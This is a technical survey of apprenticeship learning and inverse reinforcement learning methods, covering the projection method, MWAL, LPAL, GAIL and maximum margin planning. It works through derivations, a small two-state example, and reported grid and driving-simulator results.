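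The algorithm stops when μ̄ is within ε of μₑ. Each step averages μ̄ with the feature expectations of a new policy, so μ̄ is always the feature expectation vector of some mixture of the policies found so far.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised this as a method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is half the squared distance to μₑ, and the set is the convex hull of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies. That hull can have so many corners that projecting onto it directly is impractical. Frank and Wolfe's method only needs the corner that is best for a linear objective, which in an MDP can be found by solving for an optimal policy under a known reward.

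When μₑ is estimated from recordings, there may be no policy with exactly those feature expectations, and α can then exceed 1. Zahavy and colleagues cap α at 1 so that μ̄ remains an average of the feature expectations of real policies.

### Matching the behaviour and losing the reward

Suppose the two-state learner starts with the policy that always goes to s1, with μ₀ = (2, 0). If the expert is steady, μₑ is (1, 1). The first round gives the weights (−0.71, 0.71) and a margin of 1.41. The optimal policy for these weights is the expert's, so the margin in the second round is 0 and the loop stops.

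If the expert alternates, μₑ is (4/3, 2/3). The first-round weights are again (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 0.94, and the new policy again always goes to s2. The list now contains both policies in the mixture from the first section. That mixture uses the always-s2 policy with probability 2/3 and the always-s1 policy otherwise, and it matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. In the projection method, α is 2/3, μ̄ equals μₑ, and the final weights are (0, 0). The max-margin version can also return equal non-zero weights, such as (0.71, 0.71), which are just as degenerate.

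No better answer exists for the alternating expert, since only rewards that treat both states equally make alternating optimal. But the projection method also ends with zero weights for the steady expert, even though many useful rewards explain that expert's behavior. This happens because the weights are the remaining gap between the expert's feature expectations and the learner's, so they vanish when the match is perfect. The weights from the previous round happen to explain the steady expert, but an agent that used them to imitate the alternating expert would go to s2 and stay there.

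The mixture also stays in s2 once it arrives there, so if the expert's true reward were 1 for every change of state, the expert would earn 2 and the mixture only 2/3. The two state features cannot express such a reward, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The mixture can be converted into an ordinary policy that needs no coin toss at the start. In each state, the new policy chooses each action in proportion to the mixture's occupancy frequency ρ for it, a result from 2008 that Zahavy and colleagues repeat. In the example, this policy leaves s1 with probability 1/2 at each step and always stays in s2. Its feature expectations are also (4/3, 2/3).

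But some form of mixing is necessary. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) teaches the max-margin version but has it return the single policy on the list that best matches the expert. For the alternating expert, the best single policy always goes to s2, and its gap is 0.47 even though the final margin is 0.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

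Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

The proof shows how much one round must reduce the gap. Let d be the distance from μ̄ to μₑ. The new policy is optimal for the reward μₑ − μ̄, so it goes at least as far in that direction as the expert does. In the worst case it goes exactly as far, and μ̄, μₑ and μᵢ form a triangle with a right angle at μₑ. The new μ̄ is the point on the long side closest to μₑ. Since no two policies are further apart than √k/(1−γ), the new gap satisfies

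(new gap)² ≤ d² · k/(k + (1−γ)²d²).

When both versions start a round from the same point, the max-margin version does at least as well, because it can choose any mixture of the policies on the list.

While the gap is above ε, replacing the d in the denominator with ε gives a fixed rate of decrease, and the stated bound follows. For 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is about 5.6 million rounds, ignoring the constant factor. An ε of 1 is a hundredth of the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ) = 100.

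The replacement makes the bound looser than necessary, because large gaps shrink faster than small ones. Keeping d in the formula shows that 1/d² grows by at least (1−γ)²/k in every round, so k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds are enough, or 640,000 here. Zahavy and colleagues also removed the logarithm, using known results on the Frank-Wolfe method.

Zahavy and colleagues also proposed a faster variant that sometimes takes an "away step", which removes weight from a bad policy directly. Without away steps, policies from early rounds can keep some weight in the mixture long after they have stopped being useful. With them, the number of rounds grows only as log(1/ε), but the rate depends on the shape of the set of reachable feature expectations, and Zahavy and colleagues left bounding the relevant distance in terms of the MDP to later work. In their tests on a 5×5 grid and a driving simulator, averaged over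 10 runs each, away steps reduced the gap faster.

The other theorem concerns the recordings. To come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. The proof allows half of ε for errors in the estimate of μₑ and half for the gap that remains when the loop stops. Each feature's discounted sum lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of m recordings is far from the truth. Adding up this chance over all k features gives the term log(2k/δ). The factor k appears because k errors of equal size combine into a vector √k times as long, and the required number of recordings grows with the square of the accuracy.

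With the same numbers as before and δ = 0.1, the formula asks for about 9 million trajectories.

### The grid test

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128×128 grid with 64 features, one for each block of 16×16 squares. Each block had a 10% chance of having a positive reward, so a typical grid had about six rewarded blocks. Moves went in a random direction 30% of the time, as in Ng and Russell's small grid, and the discount factor was 0.99.

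Abbeel and Ng first compared their two versions with μₑ known exactly. Over 40 runs, both approached μₑ at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly faster. Their plot covers only 30 rounds, while even the improved bound allows hundreds of thousands.

They then estimated μₑ from between one and 100,000 trajectories and compared apprenticeship learning with three simpler learners. One copied the expert's action in squares that appeared in the expert's trajectories and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each block, either choosing each action as often as the expert did there or always choosing the expert's most frequent action. Averaged over 20 grids, apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. The copying learner needed trajectories that covered most of the 16,384 squares,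 and the two block rules were too crude to reach the expert's performance with any number of trajectories. Specifying in advance which blocks carried rewards further reduced the number of trajectories that apprenticeship learning needed.

Nine million trajectories are enough in the worst case the theorem covers, in which every feature varies as much as it can and all the errors add up against the learner. The grid was much easier, since most features had no effect on the reward. The comparison also favoured apprenticeship learning, because it planned with the exact transition probabilities, which the simpler learners did not use, and because it was scored on the best policy on its list. Picking that policy requires the true reward, which a real user does not have.

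### The driving simulator

In the second test, a car travelled along a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. It could steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features described its position, five for the lane or roadside and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each demonstration, and a person then selected a policy by inspection. The table shows some of the results as shares of driving time, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the selected policy.

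| Style | Colliding: demonstrator / learner | Main position | Time there: demonstrator / learner | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 / 0.000 | Right lane | 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | Right lane | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | Right lane | 0.706 / 0.745 | −0.106 |
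| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | Off-road right | 0.706 / 0.733 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | Middle lane | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced every driving style. The match was least close for the nasty driver, who spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learner.

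The weights also make sense, although no theorem guarantees this. The middle-lane driver and the right-lane nasty driver collided equally often, but only the nasty driver was trying to. The fitted rewards reflect this difference. The middle-lane reward has a weight of 0.009 on collisions and 0.813 on the middle lane, so that driver's collisions are mostly a side effect of staying in the lane.

The evidence is limited because the test had no true reward to score the policies against, and the people who selected the policies knew which style they were looking for.

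In *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) tested apprenticeship learning on a physical car in a parking lot. The car's path planner used a cost function that combined several terms, which engineers usually weight by hand. The learner instead inferred the weights from a few demonstrated trajectories, so the fitted weights were the useful product in this application.

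### Matching with successor features

The algorithms of 2004 solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round and need a person to supply the features. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, removed both requirements. Successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted sum of features after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Averaged over the policy's starting states and first actions, they give μ. They also obey the same kind of recursion as action values,

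ψ(s,a) = φ(s) + γ·E[ψ(s′,a′)],

so a neural network can learn them from single transitions and does not need complete trajectories.

The learner estimates its own μ from ψ and uses the difference μₑ − μ as its weights w, much as in the projection method. Since w·ψ(s,a) is the action value under the reward w·φ, the learner can change its policy slightly in favour of actions that score higher, then compute new weights. It keeps no list of policies. Small steps matter because, in the two-state example with an alternating expert, a learner that planned from scratch against its latest policy alone would switch forever between always going to s1 and always going to s2. A gradual learner can stop at the policy that leaves s1 half the time.

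The features are learned along with the policy. Jain and colleagues tried six kinds, and those trained to predict the next state from the current state and action worked best overall. All six depend only on the state, so the demonstrations don't need to include the expert's actions and could in principle be videos or motion-capture recordings.

The method was tested on ten simulated control tasks with walking and running bodies. For each task, the learner received one demonstration and took a million steps in the environment. Over 10 runs per task, the method's mean normalised return was 16% higher than that of its competitors, two of which had access to the expert's actions. The method did almost as well with an older, weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, but the adversarial methods, which train a separate reward model to tell the learner from the expert, did worse with it.

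The demonstrations came from a trained software agent, so the test does not show how well the method works with inconsistent human experts. The method still has to explore to find the states the expert visits. The value guarantee now depends on whether the true reward is a linear function of the learned features. Jain and colleagues expect features that distinguish many behaviours to be rich enough, and their evidence is the learner's high returns. The method never produces a lasting reward, because its weights shrink to zero as the match with the expert improves.

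Other recent work uses the expert's features differently. *SR-Reward* (2025) keeps a reward, which gives higher scores to state-action pairs that occur often in the demonstrations, and learns it from fixed recordings alone. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies a learner that sees only the feature vectors of the expert's states and actions, as when someone learns to drive from a video that shows the car's movements but not the driver's.

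Behaviour foundation models do most of their learning before they are given a demonstration, by training on a large set of recordings without rewards. A single demonstration can then specify the task. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) examines how such models imitate an expert when the environment's dynamics change. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) points out that all methods of this type that use successor features represent each task by a linear function of its reward, which blurs the reward and makes it hard to specify a precise location.

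## Syed and Schapire's game (2007) and its linear program (2008): the worst-case reward

A learner that matches an expert's feature expectations inherits the expert's mistakes. But the person who chose the features often knows which of them are desirable, for example that collisions are bad. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) used this knowledge to let the learner outperform the expert. The learner plays a game against an adversary who chooses the reward, and looks for the policy that does best relative to the expert under the worst reward the adversary can choose.

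### The game and its value

Syed and Schapire assume that every feature lies between −1 and 1 and that more of a feature is never worse. A designer has to word the features accordingly, for instance as "not touching another car" instead of "touching another car". The true weights are then non-negative, and dividing them by their total makes them sum to 1. The adversary can pick any weights of this form. The value of the game is

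v* = max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μₑ),

where π ranges over all mixture policies.

With such weights, w·(μ(π) − μₑ) is a weighted average of the learner's leads over the expert on the individual features. The adversary minimizes it by putting all the weight on the feature where the lead is smallest, so the learner has to make its smallest lead as large as possible. The true weights cannot be worse for the learner than the adversary's choice, so a learner that plays optimally earns at least v* more than the expert.

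The value v* is never negative, because the learner could copy the expert and make every lead zero. Syed and Schapire prove this differently, since their learner mixes deterministic policies and the expert may act at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the adversary chooses the reward first. The learner then knows the reward and can choose a deterministic policy that is optimal for it, which does at least as well as the expert.

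In the two-state example, suppose the learner has a single feature, "in s2", and knows that it is good, so the adversary's only choice is w = 1. An expert who alternates has a discounted total of 2/3 in s2. The agent starts in s1, so the highest possible total is 1, which it reaches by always going to s2. The game value is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A learner that matched the expert's feature expectations would also total 2/3.

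This gain depends on the sign being right. If being in s2 were bad, with a weight of −1, the same learner would earn −1 and the expert −2/3.

A designer who is unsure of the sign of a feature's weight can include both the feature and its negative. If x is the learner's total in s2, the learner's leads over the expert are then x − 2/3 and 2/3 − x. One is negative unless x = 2/3, so the learner has to match the expert. Syed and Schapire show that adding the negative of every feature, plus a feature that is always zero, covers all the rewards that Abbeel and Ng considered. This addition also forces the game value to zero. The pair "in s1" and "in s2" has the same effect, because the two totals always sum to 2, so raising one lowers the other.

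### Multiplicative weights

The textbook way to solve a zero-sum game is a linear program over its matrix of outcomes, but this matrix has a column for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire instead adapted an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that never writes the matrix out. They called the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. The learner estimates μₑ, fixes a number of rounds T, gives all k features equal weight, and then repeats these steps:

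1. Divide the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1.
2. Find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
3. Compute the policy's feature expectations μ.
4. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β^Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μₑ,ᵢ) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)).

After T rounds, the learner returns a mixture policy that gives each round's policy probability 1/T.

The exponent Gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the learner is further ahead on feature i. Since β is below 1, a larger exponent reduces that feature's weight relative to the others, so the next reward emphasises the features on which the learner is behind.

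In the alternating-expert example, with both "in s1" and "in s2" as features, always going to s2 gives the learner leads of (−1/3, 1/3), and always going to s1 gives (2/3, −2/3). A round with the s2 policy therefore shifts the weights towards s1, and a round with the s1 policy shifts them back twice as far. Starting from equal weights, with ties going to the s2 policy, the learner repeats the cycle s2, s1, s2. After any whole number of cycles, the returned policy is the mixture from the first section, which puts probability 2/3 on always going to s2 and matches the expert exactly.

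An adversary that put all its weight on the latest policy's weakest feature would bring back the endless switching from the previous section. The average of the two policies would be (3/2, 1/2), which is 1/6 short of the expert on s2. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains that, in general, responding to an opponent's last move can loop forever, while multiplicative weights have strong guarantees.

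The weights are a means of finding a policy, not an estimate of the expert's reward. In this example they stay close to (1/2, 1/2), which is a degenerate reward.

### How many rounds

Syed and Schapire prove that the learner's value is at least the expert's value plus v* − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) and

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where m is the number of expert trajectories. When planning and evaluation are exact, the recordings are long enough and the features express the true reward, ε′ is ε/3. Errors in any of these reduce ε′.

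With k features, the 2004 bound on the number of rounds grows as k log k, while the game's bound grows as log k. For the earlier case of 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the game's bound is about 1.7 million rounds, including constants. The 2004 bound was 5.6 million without its constants, but its tightened version was 640,000. The game's bound is lower than the tightened one only above roughly 220 features. At 10,000 features, it is 3.7 million rounds, compared with 100 million for the tightened bound. The comparison is slightly unfair to MWAL because its ε must also cover errors in the estimate of μₑ.

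The number of trajectories falls from about 9 million to 1.3 million in the same case with δ = 0.1. The factor k disappears because the weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum of the feature errors can't exceed the largest one. Syed and Schapire credit this improvement to their analysis rather than the algorithm, and they believe it also applies to Abbeel and Ng's projection method.

### Learning without an expert or without a model

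Setting μₑ to zero removes the need for a demonstration and turns the game into a search for the policy with the best guaranteed reward. With "in s1" and "in s2" as features, the learner maximises the smaller of the two feature totals, which sum to 2. The best possible result is (1, 1), which the learner achieves by always going to s2.

Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown transition probabilities. The learner estimates them from the expert's trajectories, but only for state-action pairs that the expert visits often. It treats every other pair as leading to a dead state. This limits how far the learner can improve on the expert, because better behaviour in places the expert rarely visits looks worthless. The analysis also requires a number of trajectories that grows with the cube of the number of states.

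### The linear program

MWAL solves a planning problem in every round and returns a mixture of up to T policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, removed both features of the method by optimising over the occupancy frequencies ρ(s,a). Their algorithm, LPAL, solves one linear program:

maximise B, subject to

B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s,a) ρ(s,a) − μₑ,ᵢ for every feature i,

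Σ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) for every state s,

ρ(s,a) ≥ 0.

In the second constraint, the left sum runs over the actions in s and the right sum runs over all state-action pairs. Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s.

The first constraint makes B the learner's smallest lead. The second is the Bellman flow constraint, which requires the discounted visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted transitions into it. Syed and colleagues prove that any ρ that satisfies the flow constraints belongs to a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. That policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a)/Σ ρ(s,a′), where the sum is over the actions in s.

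The flow constraints are linear, so an average of several policies' frequencies also satisfies them. This is why a mixture of policies can be converted into a single policy, as in the previous section, and why the single policy the program returns is no worse than the best mixture.

In the two-state example with the feature "in s2", the program has four frequencies to choose. Writing ρ₁₂ for going from s1 to s2, and so on, the flow constraints are

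ρ₁₁ + ρ₁₂ = 1 + 0.5(ρ₁₁ + ρ₂₁) and

ρ₂₁ + ρ₂₂ = 0.5(ρ₁₂ + ρ₂₂).

For the alternating expert, B can be at most ρ₂₁ + ρ₂₂ − 2/3. The solution is ρ₁₂ = ρ₂₂ = 1 and the other two zero, which gives B = 1/3. Dividing each ρ by the total for its state gives a policy that goes to s2 with probability 1 from both states.

On a 128×128 grid with four actions, the program has 65,537 variables. That is large but feasible, whereas the game matrix would have 4^16,384 columns.

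### Running times

Syed and colleagues compared LPAL with three versions of MWAL on grids similar to Abbeel and Ng's. Each action had a 30% chance of moving the agent to a random state. Each region of the grid was a feature, and the expert was optimal for a random reward on a few regions. The learners received the expert's exact feature expectations. The table gives the average time in seconds, over 10 trials on a desktop computer, to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value. One version of MWAL plans by value iteration and another by policy iteration, the standard methods for solving an MDP. The third, MWAL-Dual, plans with a linear program in each round, which lets it combine its policies into one stationary policy.

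| Grid | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48×48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48×48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 128×128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256×256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL was always fastest, by a factor of more than 100 with many regions but only 2.5 on the largest grid. In the 48×48 rows, going from 64 to 2,304 features less than doubles the logarithmic bound on the number of rounds, but MWAL with policy iteration took 40 times as long. The bound doesn't include the time per round, which grows with k because each round has to evaluate the policy on every feature.

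### Beating bad drivers

Both papers used a simulator of a three-lane highway to test whether the learner can outperform an expert. The three features, all marked as good, were avoiding collisions, staying on the road and speed.

In the 2007 test, one expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, hitting cars 1.1 times per second. The projection method reproduced this behaviour exactly, while MWAL kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection method matched this expert too, while MWAL drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road.

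MWAL gave the same figures with no expert, so the signs of the features were enough to produce safe driving, and the bad expert's demonstrations made no visible difference.

The 2008 test used three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. Syed and colleagues scored each policy by its average value over 10,000 random sets of weights.

| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
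|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids cars | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The highest possible totals were 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other features, so the average score could not exceed 6.67 if the weights summed to 1. Syed and colleagues probably didn't normalise the weights they drew, which would change the scale of the scores but not their order.

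LPAL and MWAL have the same guarantee, but MWAL did better each time. Syed and colleagues attribute this to ties between solutions of the linear program. The fast expert already drives at top speed, so no learner can beat it on that feature and the game value is zero. Any policy that also drives at top speed and is no worse than the expert on the other features therefore solves the linear program, even if it has many avoidable collisions. MWAL's weights never reach exactly zero, so each of its policies is optimal for a reward that includes all three features, which probably explains its advantage. Syed and colleagues recommend LPAL for large problems and MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal.

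### One objective, different classes of reward

The linear program needs a variable for every state-action pair, which rules out problems such as controlling a robot's joints. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, put the earlier methods into a common form that a neural network policy can optimise. Stated for rewards instead of the costs they use, the learner minimises

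max over R in 𝓡 of (expert's value under R − learner's value under R),

where 𝓡 is a chosen class of rewards. If 𝓡 contains all w·φ with w of length at most 1, the maximum is Abbeel and Ng's matching gap. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the objective is that of MWAL and LPAL. With the single feature "in s2", the first class allows weights from −1 to 1 and leads the learner to copy the alternating expert's 2/3, while the other class allows only w = 1 and leads it to 1.

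Ho and colleagues sample trajectories from the current policy, find the worst reward in the class, and change the policy slightly to do better under it. A simple formula gives the worst reward for both linear classes. Each iteration takes one small policy step instead of solving a complete planning problem, but the learner may end in a local optimum. On 64×64 grids, where LPAL finds the global optimum, the new method reached at least 98% of LPAL's performance. With 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes and LPAL took about 10.

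Ho and colleagues also trained policies on a driving simulator with 610 sensor readings. They judged that the learned behaviour resembled the human demonstrations, although the evasive human driver averaged 149.5 km/h and the learner 110.4 km/h.

### From linear rewards to a discriminator

Linear classes still need someone to choose the features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced them with a neural network called a discriminator. The method, known as GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data. Here D(s,a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Training raises

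E[log D(s,a)] over the expert's pairs + E[log(1 − D(s,a))] over the learner's,

and the learner's policy receives the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is high for pairs that look like the expert's.

With a perfect discriminator, the maximum of this expression is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy frequencies. This divergence measures how far apart the two are and is zero only when they are identical. Unlike a linear reward on the two state features, a discriminator can distinguish the alternating expert from the mixture that stays in s2, because the expert never stays there. But exact imitation loses the advantage of the 2007 game because nothing marks s2 as good, so the learner copies the alternating expert and earns 2/3.

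Ho and Ermon compared the classes on simulated control tasks, with the same amount of practice for each. The table shows average returns for three bodies with the smallest set of demonstrations, which was 4 trajectories for the hopper and the ant and 80 for the humanoid. Each trajectory was about 50 steps long.

| Task | Random policy | Expert | Weights of length ≤ 1 | Non-negative weights | GAIL |
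|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 14 | 3,571 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Ant | −70 | 4,228 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 123 | 9,575 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

The linear classes did well on the hopper but much worse than random on the ant, where their features evidently left out something important to the task. GAIL scored higher than the expert on the humanoid, but by less than the spread between episodes, so the result isn't evidence that it outperformed the expert. GAIL used few demonstrations but a lot of practice, including 75 million state-action pairs for the humanoid. Ho and Ermon say that it needed about as much practice as training the experts on the true reward.

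### Stability and cost since 2025

MWAL's guarantee depends on the game being linear in both the weights and the mixture, so that averaging the rounds leads to a solution. The game is no longer linear when the players are neural networks. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a paper on learning simulators, attributes cycling in generative adversarial networks to both players having non-convex losses. It lists divergence and mode collapse, where the outputs have little variety, as the other common failures.

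Using the discriminator's output as a reward also causes trouble in imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes how an overconfident discriminator can score poor behaviour as almost certainly the expert's. The reward −log(1 − D) has no upper limit (it is 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 9.2 at D = 0.9999), so such errors make it spike. The survey suggests capping the reward. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) keeps D between 0.01 and 0.99, and finds that GAIL's returns are generally less steady during training than those of a competing method, RAIL. Most earlier work had tried to stabilise the discriminator, so *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) instead learns the formula that turns D into a reward.

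Engineers still use the approach where they can control these problems. *ADP* (2026) trains humanoid robots to walk using a discriminator that scores short windows of movement, and penalizes the discriminator's gradient to keep training stable.

But stable training does not guarantee a good policy. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL for about 5 million steps on a game played with a peg and a ball, using several stabilising measures. The discriminator's loss settled near 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing, and its accuracy was 55–60%. By that measure the learner had nearly matched the expert, but it played poorly. The discriminator had still learned something useful, since its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. The reward used to train the expert included the same distance, and the paper suggests using a discriminator to find such features even when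 it fails as a reward.

Some recent methods do without adversarial training. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) argues that such training is unstable and sensitive to settings, which makes it hard to recover a reliable reward. In its alternative, each reward update makes the expert's demonstrations more likely. The paper describes recent non-adversarial methods as a revival of early apprenticeship learning.

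## Maximum margin planning (2006): a margin over policies that grows with their error

Most methods from 2000 to 2008 put the expert and the learner in the same environment, but a robot that crosses open country has to plan on maps it has never seen. Its perception software measures slope, vegetation and obstacles, and its planner searches for the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers have to turn the measurements into costs, usually by adjusting the costs by hand until the robot behaves well. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed learning the costs from paths that an expert demonstrates on several maps.

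### Many maps, one set of weights

Each training example consists of a map, a demonstrated path and a loss function. The map is an MDP of its own, with its own states, start and goal, but the features mean the same thing on every map. The learner looks for a single weight vector w under which the best plan on each map is close to the demonstrated one. Because the weights apply to features and not to places, the same w also gives the costs on a new map. (A cost is a negative reward, so the cheapest path is the one with the highest reward.)

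The loss function defines how close a policy is to the expert's. It assigns each state-action pair a nonnegative loss ℓ(s,a), and a policy's total loss is L(π) = Σ ℓ(s,a) ρ(s,a), where ρ(s,a) is how often the policy visits the pair. For path planning, a natural loss counts the cells that the planner visits and the expert did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed version that treats nearby paths as nearly right. A designer who knows that certain cells are bad can give them a high loss.

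This makes the problem one of structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that predicts many linked outputs together. The cells of a path are linked because each must adjoin the next, so a model that classified every cell separately could easily return cells that don't form a path.

### The quadratic program

For n maps, the learner has to minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ ζᵢ,

subject to

w·μₑ,ᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μ(π) + Lᵢ(π)

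for every map i and every policy π on it. Here μₑ,ᵢ is the total of the features along the demonstrated path, and ζᵢ is the slack for map i. Without slack, the expert's lead over π has to be at least the loss of π. A path that strays from the demonstration by one cell only has to be slightly worse, while a path through the wrong valley has to be much worse. The full version of the program can also weight the maps to make up for differences in path length, and it can square the slack.

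The program minimizes the length of w, as a support vector machine does, because scaling up the weights would otherwise turn any positive lead into one of the required size. *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that a constant margin, such as 1, is arbitrary, since rescaling the weights absorbs any change in it. Likewise, if the program needs no slack, doubling every loss would only double the weights, but the ratios between the losses do affect the answer.

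In the two-state example, suppose each action that differs from the steady expert's has a loss of 1, discounted like a reward. The expert always goes to s2, so a policy's loss is its discounted number of moves to s1.

| Policy | Expert's lead | Loss | Lead at w = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to s1 | w2 − w1 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 | 2 |
| Alternate | (w2 − w1)/3 | 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 | 2/3 |

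Both constraints require w2 − w1 to be at least 2. The shortest weight vector that satisfies them is (−1, 1), where both are tight. With a constant margin of 1, the constraint for always going to s1 would require a difference of only 1, but the constraint for alternating would require 3. The weights would then be (−1.5, 1.5), determined only by the constraint for alternating, the policy most like the expert's.

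Both constraints are tight because, under (−1, 1), each departure from the expert's action lowers the action value by exactly 1, which is also its loss. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a program that directly requires the expert's action value to exceed that of every alternative by at least 1 in every state, with a separate slack for each state-action pair. The program also gives (−1, 1) in this example. If the expert's action leads by at least 1 in every state, the expert's policy leads any other policy by at least that policy's loss, so the program's constraints imply the loss-scaled ones for this choice of loss. But the program needs the expert's action in every state, and a demonstrated path covers only some of them.

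If C, the weight on slack, is 1 or more, its exact value doesn't affect the solution and the slack is zero. If C is below 1, the solution is (−C, C), a shorter weight vector that leaves a slack of 2 − 2C.

### One value function in place of every policy

The program has one constraint per policy, too many to write down. But all the constraints for one map have the same left-hand side, so they all hold if the one with the largest right-hand side holds. Finding that constraint is an ordinary planning problem with the reward w·φ(s,a) + ℓ(s,a), because the features and the loss both add up over state-action pairs. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (2021) calls a score with the loss added a loss-augmented score, and uses such scores to extend the margin from two classes to any set of structured outputs.

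Linear programming duality then turns the planning problem into constraints. The largest loss-augmented value equals the smallest possible value of Σ p₀(s)v(s), where p₀ is the starting distribution and v is any function with

v(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + ℓ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for every state and action. A function that satisfies these inequalities is nowhere below the optimal loss-augmented values, and the optimal values satisfy them too. The learner can therefore treat v as a set of extra variables and require

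w·μₑ + ζ ≥ Σ p₀(s)v(s).

If some v meets both conditions, the expert beats every policy by at least the required margin. The number of constraints now grows only linearly with the number of state-action pairs and maps.

In the two-state example with w = (−1, 1), the values v = (0, 2) satisfy all four inequalities with equality. The last constraint is also tight, because the agent starts in s1, where v is 0, and the expert's value is w·(1, 1) = 0.

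Solving this quadratic program is still at least as hard as solving the linear program for a single MDP. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to handle maps whose quadratic program was too large for a general solver to hold in memory, using planners that are much faster than such a solver.

### A subgradient from one plan

At the solution, each slack is exactly as large as its constraint requires. Substituting this value for ζ removes the constraints and leaves a function of w alone:

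c(w) = (1/n) Σ [max over π of (w·μ(π) + Lᵢ(π)) − w·μₑ,ᵢ] + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/C.

The bracketed term is a hinge loss. It is zero when the demonstration beats every alternative by the required margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the largest shortfall.

The bracket also limits how badly the learner can imitate. Let π̂ be the plan that is best under w without the loss. Its value is at least the demonstration's, so

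L(π̂) ≤ w·μ(π̂) + L(π̂) − w·μₑ,

and the right-hand side is at most the bracket. Reducing c(w) therefore reduces an upper bound on the loss of the final plan. The loss itself would be hard to minimise directly, because it jumps whenever the best plan changes.

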